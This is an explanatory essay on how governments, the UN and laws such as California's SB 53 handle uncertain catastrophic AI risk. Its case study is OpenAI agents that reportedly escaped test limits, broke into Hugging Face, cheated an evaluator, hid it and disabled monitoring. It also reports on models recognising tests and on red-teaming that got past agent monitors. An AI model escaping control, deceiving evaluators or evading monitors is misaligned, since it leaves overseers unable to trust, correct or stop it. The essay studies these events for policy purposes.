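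Even these participants saw the reversal within minutes and had nothing at stake. People who lived through two years of changing advice on airborne spread may have reacted differently, and no experiment has followed trust or behaviour over a period like that. The ranges in the experiments were also mostly narrow, such as a few per cent on either side of an unemployment figure. An honest range for the yearly chance of a catastrophe may run from one in 100 to one in 10,000. Readers might see that as candour or as a sign that the experts know nothing, and officials cannot tell from these studies which reaction to expect.

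## From 2023: government and international assessments of AI risk

Expert estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a global catastrophe run from almost zero to more than one in ten, a far wider range than those in most experiments on communicating uncertainty. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, and engineers cannot draw a reliable fault tree for systems whose inner workings they only partly understand. Governments and international bodies have still published assessments since 2023. Most describe what AI systems can do, how they might cause harm and where experts disagree, without giving probabilities.

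### National and international assessments

In October 2023, a week before it hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the British government published a discussion paper called *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*. Civil servants wrote it, and outside experts commented on it. These experts included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned of catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan, an American computer scientist who doubts such warnings. The paper said that many experts thought people were very unlikely to lose control of advanced AI, while many others thought it a real possibility, but it gave no figure for either view. The department that published the paper was responsible for correcting it.

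At the summit the government launched what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests new models, often before companies release them. The institute's staff write its reports and usually share the results with the company first. The reports mainly give test scores, so they show uncertainty as a margin of error more than as disagreement between experts. The institute has said that its tests cannot show that a model is safe, which guards against false reassurance. If a minister misused the scores, the statistics regulator could object, but only the institute can correct the tests.

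Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, whose staff write its evaluations. In 2025 the commerce secretary also told it to defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. It therefore has an interest in how American models compare with foreign ones, a milder form of the conflict that compromised the Atomic Energy Commission. That September it reported that the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for American models. Outsiders can repeat the test on downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models, but most of the leading American models are not available to download.

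The Information Quality Act's rules on correction and peer review apply to such evaluations, but not to documents the government does not release. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models in August 2026 but did not release it.

The countries at Bletchley also asked for a regular scientific report. The British government commissioned it and chose Bengio as chair, and the AI Security Institute houses its secretariat, according to IISD, a research institute. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues (2026) write that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of an advisory panel. Australia nominated a research director at its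 national science agency, according to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026*. The nominees comment on drafts, but the writers alone decide the content. Governments have much more power over the climate panel, whose summaries they approve line by line.

The International Report describes the competing views when experts disagree. The 2025 edition said that some experts thought a loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Readers could not tell how many experts held each view. The next edition, or one of the shorter updates issued between editions, can correct a finding, but people who relied on the old version may not see the correction.

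### The UN panel's report of July 2026

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They serve for three years as individuals, and Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. Also in February, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "Less hype, less fear" and more evidence, AFP reported in *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI as leaders weigh message* (2026). Tony Oweke, who has negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a body loses authority unless it has both political legitimacy and freedom from political influence.

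The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Staff of the United Nations University helped with drafting and answered to the panel on content. The panel planned to consult outside experts more widely after publication. The report represents a "broad consensus", so no member has to endorse every point, but it does not record who objected to what.

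Outside reviewers would probably have caught some mistakes, though the two described here don't concern catastrophes. The executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the chapter it summarizes says roughly 60%, compares 2018 with 1940, and refers only to the United States. Elsewhere, the text gives 1.2% a year as economists' median forecast of what AI will add to American productivity growth, but the footnote describes the same figure as total productivity growth, which also has other causes.

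Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, described the report's findings on AI and inequality as "independently verified" in a United Nations release. The panel's job is to summarise existing research. Agreement among 40 scientists on a summary is useful evidence, but it does not verify the findings.

The report's main statement on catastrophe is that the gap between what AI can do and what people can do to manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel attached no probability or level of confidence to this statement. At the launch, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). That is true, but it doesn't indicate how large the risk is, because it would be true of a risk of one in three or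 one in a billion.

The panel wrote that AI is making biological weapons easier to develop, but that the extent of the danger from people acting without a state's support is poorly understood. It also found little evidence on whether existing rules for AI work. The report does not cover military uses of AI, which are outside the panel's mandate, so a government that relied on it alone would miss some of the ways AI could contribute to a war.

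### The September brief on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The panel can also issue short briefs on urgent subjects. It published the first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. The brief is about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser) that had escaped the limits of OpenAI's tests and broken into systems at another company, Hugging Face. According to its web page for the brief, the panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR and wider research.

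The panel separated what had happened from what might follow. It reported as fact that the agents had got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and that no human had directed the individual steps. It then considered how the same behaviour could be more dangerous in more capable agents. It defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. It did not treat the incident as proof of a coming catastrophe, and it did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when one might happen. It added that although the incident had ended harmlessly, stopping these agents did not show that people could stop more capable ones.

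Claims about why the agents behaved as they did are more disputed than claims about the facts or possible futures. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel called neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation" of the incident, but said it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. A reader can accept every fact in the brief and still reject this second explanation. If neglect of security is a sufficient explanation, better security would largely solve the problem, but if the second explanation is also right, agents will keep looking for ways out, and security will have to improve as fast as the agents do.

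The press release also included the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a sweeping judgement that newspapers could easily quote without the panel's reservations. One sentence appears twice in the same quotation, a sign of haste. The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post later versions on the same page, with earlier ones listed below, so that anyone can see what has changed. This is better than the World Health Organization's practice when it changed its advice on airborne spread without announcing it, although readers still have to return to the page to learn of a correction.

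### The evidence dilemma as a reason to publish early

Both international reports cite the evidence dilemma to justify working at this speed. Governments that act early, on weak evidence, may adopt useless or harmful measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, harm from AI may already have happened. The UN panel calls the problem "serious but not insurmountable".

An example with invented numbers shows when it is better to publish before review. Suppose a finding about AI stays useful for 12 months, until newer systems overtake it, and has a 10% chance of being wrong. A six-month review would cut that chance to 2% but leave only six useful months. On average, publishing at once gives 10.8 months of correct information and 1.2 months of wrong information, while waiting gives about 5.9 and 0.1 months. Publishing at once is therefore better unless a month of wrong information does more than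 about four and a half times as much harm as a month of correct information does good. If the finding stayed useful for ten years, the review would be worth the wait, because it would give more correct information and less wrong information.

This supports publishing early about fast-changing matters, such as what the latest agents can do, but not skipping review of figures that change slowly, such as the share of new jobs since 1940. It also does not show that governments should act early, because an expensive regulation is much harder to withdraw than a brief. The early version also has to make its uncertainty clear, which the World Health Organization did not do when it denied that COVID-19 was airborne.

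Some of the delay in the evidence also comes from waiting for companies to disclose it, rather than from the science itself. The activity of OpenAI's agents began in May 2026, but outsiders could not study it until the companies disclosed it. Faster disclosure would have eased the dilemma without requiring anyone to act on weaker evidence.

### What official testers can check

The UN panel wrote that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. Some laws require disclosure, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance "largely depends on developer goodwill". British and American testers have worked mostly under voluntary agreements. A company that dislikes a report could offer less access next time, so testers have a reason to be tactful even if nobody asks them to be.

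Testers also withhold some of what they find. When the British institute published its first results in May 2024, it did not name the five models it had tested. Publishing the exact questions from a test of knowledge about biological weapons could help an attacker or let developers train a model on the answers. But when a report leaves out both the model's name and the questions, outsiders have little to judge the results by except the testers' reputation.

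Some models can recognise a test, a newer problem that even full access would not solve. Suppose that testers run a model 300 times and it never breaks its safety instructions. If it broke them 1% of the time, 300 runs would have only a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. But if the model recognised the test in 240 of those runs and behaved well for that reason, only the other 60 count, and the testers can be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 5%. They may not know how many runs to discard.

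In July 2026, a model that the institute was testing with internet access submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute published an investigation in October and said that no harm had resulted. It deserves credit for its openness, but the investigation was not independent because the institute was examining its own test.

Findings also go out of date quickly. In July the UN panel cited a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete had doubled every four to seven months. In November METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Tasks would become about ten times as long in a year at METR's rate, compared with 3.3 times at the slow end of the July range. At METR's rate, they would also more than double in the 120 days that an American agency may take to answer a request for correction. The UN panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, according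 to its page for the *Preliminary Report*.

### Bengio's part in both international reports

The UN panel's July report shares contributors with the International Report and draws on it, so a warning that appears in both may seem more independently confirmed than it is. Bengio leads the International Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the Indian computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran contributed to both. The UN panel's report cites the International Report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma and the dependence on developers' goodwill. It also lists the International Report twice in its references, under different numbers, which could lead readers to count it as two separate sources.

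Suppose a warning is initially as likely to be sound as not, and each report has an 80% chance of being right about it. One report that supports the warning raises the probability that it is sound to 80%. A second, fully independent report that also supports it raises the probability to 94%. If the second report only repeats the first, the probability stays at 80%. The actual case is somewhere in between, because the UN panel has 39 other members, who do not simply follow Bengio.

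Bengio also has other ties to the British government. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that the government gave notice in April 2025 of a £720,000 contract, awarded without competition, to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a government research programme that funds a project he leads. Kahl argues that nobody has been shown to check how these roles fit together, but does not argue that any of them is improper. Governments could easily reduce the problem by choosing a different chair for one of the two reports.

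Ahmed (2026) alleges in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. The panel's July report lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Publishing the list lets outsiders look for conflicts of interest, but it does not show whether money affected a finding. The September brief was not favourable to OpenAI.

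### Whether the reports overstate or understate the danger

Some critics think the UN panel makes speculative dangers look like science. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that OpenAI's agents did what their developers had built them to do. They say the developers gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced the rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. The critics also object to treating the agents' written reasoning as evidence of motives. The panel had said that words such as "cheat" were shorthand for behaviour and did not imply a humanlike mind, but the critics found passages that went further, including one that described agents as willingly making a sacrifice for the group.

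In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) makes the related complaint that the July report's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls talk of "rogue" agents unhelpful for similar reasons, but also reports that researchers are increasingly concerned.

These critics are right that such language can shift attention from a company's decisions to its software. But their argument is mainly about who is responsible, and an agent that gets past its safeguards is dangerous whether or not it has anything like a motive. Tucker and colleagues prefer to rely on companies' legal liability, which does not require settling the dispute about catastrophe. The panel had discussed liability and noted that some losses would be too large for a single firm to pay. The public still needs to know how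 likely those losses are. The brief said that some experts found outcomes as severe as human extinction plausible, others thought them highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate existed. Tucker and colleagues think this presumed neutrality supports a contested story.

The reports may also understate the danger. In a message that The Millennium Project (2026) published in May, Bengio wrote that the UN panel's members were much more worried about current harms, inequality and the concentration of power. He said there was "pushback" against more hypothetical dangers, and he expected the report to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow. A document that 40 people must broadly accept will tend to omit claims that a determined minority opposes, even sound ones.

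The July report did mention loss of control in the end, though not at length, and the panel devoted its first brief to the subject two months later. That weakens the complaint about omission, but not the complaint about probabilities. A finance ministry comparing AI with pandemics still needs at least a rough probability. The panel could have published the range of its members' estimates, labelled as opinion. Its 40 members come from many fields and include several who think the danger is exaggerated, so readers would have learned more from that range than from the statement that experts disagree.

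## From 2024: laws against false statements about catastrophic AI risk

The UN's AI panel found that officials assess AI models mainly from the test data that developers choose to share. Developers also keep the records of their models' failures, and may use their strongest models internally for months before outsiders see them. If a developer leaves out a failed test, the official assessment will probably leave it out too. Peer reviewers are unlikely to catch the omission, because they have the same information as the authors. Since 2024, lawmakers have tried to address this by requiring companies to disclose more and by penalising false statements.

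### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or $500 million in damage, to have a way to shut the model down, and to get a yearly independent audit. Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening against a state bill, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that a law covering only the largest models could "give the public a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

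Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies get powers to check what the companies say. The disclosures are meant to give lawmakers better evidence for later rules. One of the academics who led the 2025 group also helped write the 2026 report and has since joined the AI company Anthropic. Another contributor has joined OpenAI, and a third now works for the state office that receives the companies' reports. The 2026 report discloses these moves, which came after the work, but its favourable view of the approach does not come from disinterested outsiders.

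In September 2025 Newsom signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. An earlier version, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that created a serious danger. The final law requires no audits, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. One amendment made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Without audits, checking companies' statements depends mainly on the state's Attorney General, the only person who can sue for the fines.

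### What the false-statement clause covers

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The section also prohibits a large frontier developer from making such a statement about whether it is following its own published safety framework. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

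The Act's penalty section mentions only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that lies about the danger of its model breaks the law but faces no fine under the Act.

The subject matter is also narrow. The law firm O’Melveny notes that a danger counts as catastrophic only if it involves certain kinds of conduct by the model:

- helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
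- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that the definition excludes harm from information that was already public and from lawful federal activity. The harm must also come from a single incident of this kind, so the clause does not cover a false claim that a chatbot is safe for children, however many children it affects, although other laws may.

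The Act does not define "materially". In American securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A court might adapt this test by asking whether the statement could change what a reasonable customer, official or member of the public thought about the danger. Misreporting the result of a safety test might meet that standard, though getting its date wrong rarely would. The clause applies to exaggeration as well as reassurance, so a company could breach it by inventing a frightening ability to make its model seem more powerful.

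A company has a defence if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The statement may be unreasonable if an executive sincerely believed it but never looked at the test results. An executive who knows that a technically defensible statement will mislead people is not acting in good faith.

The clause isn't limited to formal reports, so it can apply to interviews, blog posts and posts on social media.

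### One statement put through the test

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue announces that its new model "cannot help anyone make a biological weapon". Its testers had already tried 400 times to get dangerous help from the model and had succeeded 8 times.

The company is a large frontier developer, so the clause applies and the Attorney General can seek a fine. The subject qualifies because help with a biological weapon is on the list and could kill more than 50 people. The statement is false because the attempts succeeded 2% of the time. It is probably also material, because a hospital or health department would want to know that someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting dangerous help at least once, if attempts are independent.

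The company might reply that its press office had never seen the test results. That could show that the press officer acted in good faith, but it's hard to call it reasonable for a company to announce test results without asking its own testers.

The case is harder if all 400 attempts failed and a weakness came to light a month later, because the company had evidence when it made the claim. But 400 failures show only that the success rate is probably below 0.75%, and at that rate someone who tried 50 times would have about a 31% chance of succeeding. "Cannot" was therefore too strong from the start, and a court would have to decide whether it was unreasonable. A company that wrote "our testers made 400 attempts and got no dangerous help" would face little legal risk. If it learned of the weakness and then repeated that sentence without disclosing the weakness, it would be making a new statement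 and would need a new defence.

### What the state learns and what it may publish

A large frontier developer must publish its safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can later compare it with the public one.

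Other information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report incidents too, according to Sidley's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*.

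The law exempts the incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblower reports from the state's public records act, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Officials may share reports with the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

Voters will mainly see the annual report on incidents that the Office must give the Legislature. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the first due date as 1 January 2027. The Office must anonymize and combine the information. If six companies reported nine incidents between them, a reader of the annual report could learn that there were nine, but not how many each company reported. Nor could the reader check a company's claim that it had none. Officials can compare that claim with the confidential reports,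 so the public depends on them to notice a false claim and act.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The states differ mainly in how they check what companies disclose.

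New York's RAISE Act requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the state's attorney general could sue companies that failed to report or made false statements. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office within the state's financial regulator will assess large developers and publish reports each year.

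From 2028, Illinois will be the first state to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, a requirement that California dropped, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors with access to a company's records could find the 8 successful attempts in the example above before anyone was hurt. Their reports will be more useful if they cover the accuracy of the company's public statements as well as whether it followed its procedures. If companies choose and pay their auditors, as they do in financial auditing, the auditors will have a reason not to offend them.

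The European Union sets much larger fines, but for misleading regulators rather than the public. Its AI Act of 2024 allows the European Commission to request information from companies that make general-purpose models. If a company intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

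The word "incomplete" also makes the European rule stricter about omissions. A company that answers the Commission's question truthfully but leaves out its worst test result could be fined even if nothing in the answer is misleading. But the rule covers only answers to the Commission's requests, so it doesn't apply to a reassuring blog post. Such a post is easier to challenge in California, though the maximum fine there is a tiny fraction of the European one.

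### California's suit against OpenAI

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an attack in which its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The UN's AI panel examined the attack in its September brief. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). About 700 agents took part, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026). OpenAI does not dispute these basic facts.

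California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September, as Holtzclaw reported. By the end of that month he had served a subpoena on the company (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A public interest law group had filed its own suit by 29 September (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta sued in San Francisco on 16 November.

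The state's case concerns both dangerous testing and what OpenAI told people. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure test environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI in fact deliberately tested without safeguards that it builds into its released models. The complaint alleges that for weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

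The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and withheld details of other incidents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. His reply is more about how OpenAI behaved after the attack than about whether its earlier assurances were accurate.

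The case is at its first stage, and the court has not ruled on whether any assurance was misleading, so the state's claims remain allegations. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Bonta repeating his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, but this is not further evidence for them.

The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and a claim under it can be based on a breach of another law. OpenAI's alleged failure to follow its own internal policies resembles a breach of a duty in SB 53. But neither the opening paragraphs of the complaint nor the press accounts by Boone and Holtzclaw mention a claim under SB 53.

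Violations of the older law are easier for the state to prove. The law prohibits practices likely to deceive the public, without requiring proof that the company meant to deceive, and it has no exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state also does not have to show that the assurances concerned a danger to more than 50 people or a billion dollars of property. But the fine is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to the Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*. The state would need 400 violations to reach the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53, though a court may count violations by the number of people a statement reached. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them.

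SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack either. According to Pho, the state said the attack fell below the Act's reporting threshold. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The first annual report to the Legislature may therefore leave out the best-known AI incident of the year. SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

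A separate accusation, by the advocacy group the Midas Project, does rely on SB 53. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that the Act requires, in which it promised to rate each new model from one to three on four dangers, including loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company then released at least two models without publishing any of these ratings. It did assess them under an older internal framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. Because this is a statement about compliance, it could itself breach the second part of the clause if it is wrong, unless OpenAI made it reasonably and in good faith. No court has considered the accusation.

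### Whether such clauses make companies say less

One objection to punishing false statements is that companies will make fewer statements of any kind. Lawyers advised chemical companies to say less in the 1980s, and the OpenAI case gives lawyers new reasons to offer the same advice. California's complaint cites OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the company could have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face. It also cites the company's reports that agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state would have had less to quote against a rival that had published none of this.

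The fine alone is unlikely to silence a large company, since a firm with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A lawsuit does more harm through legal fees and damage to the company's reputation, and the state can demand internal documents. This harm is greatest for companies whose public claims differ from their records, and the law is meant to discourage such claims. But a careful company may also drop an accurate sentence if it cannot predict how a court will read it. American free speech law reduces that danger for opinions on public questions, which it protects far more strongly than misleading commercial claims.

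SB 53's defenders can reply that the Act limits how much a company can leave undisclosed, because the company must publish a framework and report its risk assessments and their results. A company that releases a model without a report breaks the law even if it says nothing. It must also explain any material change to its framework within 30 days, so it can't quietly remove a promise.

This reply is only partly convincing, because each company writes its own framework and the Act sets no minimum detail for the summaries. OpenAI is open to the Midas Project's accusation because it promised ratings on four dangers. If a company promised only to "consider relevant risks", it would be almost impossible to show that it had broken its promise. A regulator could remove this incentive to make vague promises by requiring every company to disclose the same minimum facts, whatever its framework promised.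 These could include the number of test attempts, the number that succeeded and any result that contradicts the summary.

The law has been in force for less than a year, so it is too soon to tell whether companies have become vaguer. Comparing reports on similar models from before and after January 2026 could help, but the models have changed so much that it would be hard to tell what caused any difference.

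### Outside evaluators and redactions

Neither the Attorney General nor the Office of Emergency Services can routinely watch a company's tests, but outside evaluators can if the company lets them. Under SB 53, large developers must explain how they use such evaluators, but they do not have to use any.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of the nonprofit METR had much the same access as Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four organisations. The organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

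There is already some evidence that such access produces unwelcome findings. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks trying to get past the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported several ways around it. It also found that when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring a whole category of training runs, a gap that readers could not have found from the company's own assurances. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

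Whether a redaction matters depends on what it hides. Removing the steps of an attack protects the public without changing the report's conclusion. But if an evaluator finds three serious faults and the company removes one as confidential, the published report is accurate but understates the danger. SB 53 requires companies to describe their redactions in the documents they publish under the Act, but this rule does not cover an evaluator's own report. Evaluators could close most of this gap by stating how many findings they had to remove and whether the full text would support a harsher conclusion.

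Delay matters less when reporting a lasting fault than when testing a new model, because the test results may be out of date within months. The larger weakness is that the company decides which outside evaluators get access, what they may examine and whether to renew the agreement, so they have the same reason to be tactful as official testers. New York's new office and Illinois's auditors will at least get their authority from the law, so a company cannot end their scrutiny by ending a contract.

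### Governments' own statements

SB 53's false-statement clause applies to developers, not to the state, so the Act imposes no penalty if the Office of Emergency Services wrongly tells the Legislature that serious incidents are rare. There is similarly little penalty for other false official statements about catastrophes. Americans can ask a federal agency to correct its information but cannot make a court enforce the request, and Britain's statistics regulator can criticise a minister but not fine one. The Italian official who reassured L'Aquila before its earthquake went on trial for deaths his words had helped to cause, but nobody would have prosecuted him for the same unfounded words if the earthquake had not come.

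There are reasons for treating governments differently. Ministers answer to parliaments and voters. A law against misleading the public could let a new government prosecute its predecessors over political arguments, and judges would have to decide which of many disputed official claims were false. These reasons are weakest for technical claims about a catastrophe, because voters can rarely tell that such a claim was wrong and the evidence is often in the government's own files.

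The British government has proposed something closer to an equivalent duty. In September 2025 it introduced the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, after a long campaign by the families of 97 football supporters who died because of a crush at Hillsborough stadium in 1989. The police had given false accounts of the disaster. As introduced, the bill would make it a crime for a public authority or official to mislead the public, intentionally or recklessly, in a way they knew or should have known was seriously improper. This would be harder to prove than a violation of California's law for AI companies. A minister who sincerely repeated that beef was safe, without the conditions on which its safety depended, would probably not commit the offence, while a company that made the same kind of omission about a dangerous model would have to show that it was reasonable.
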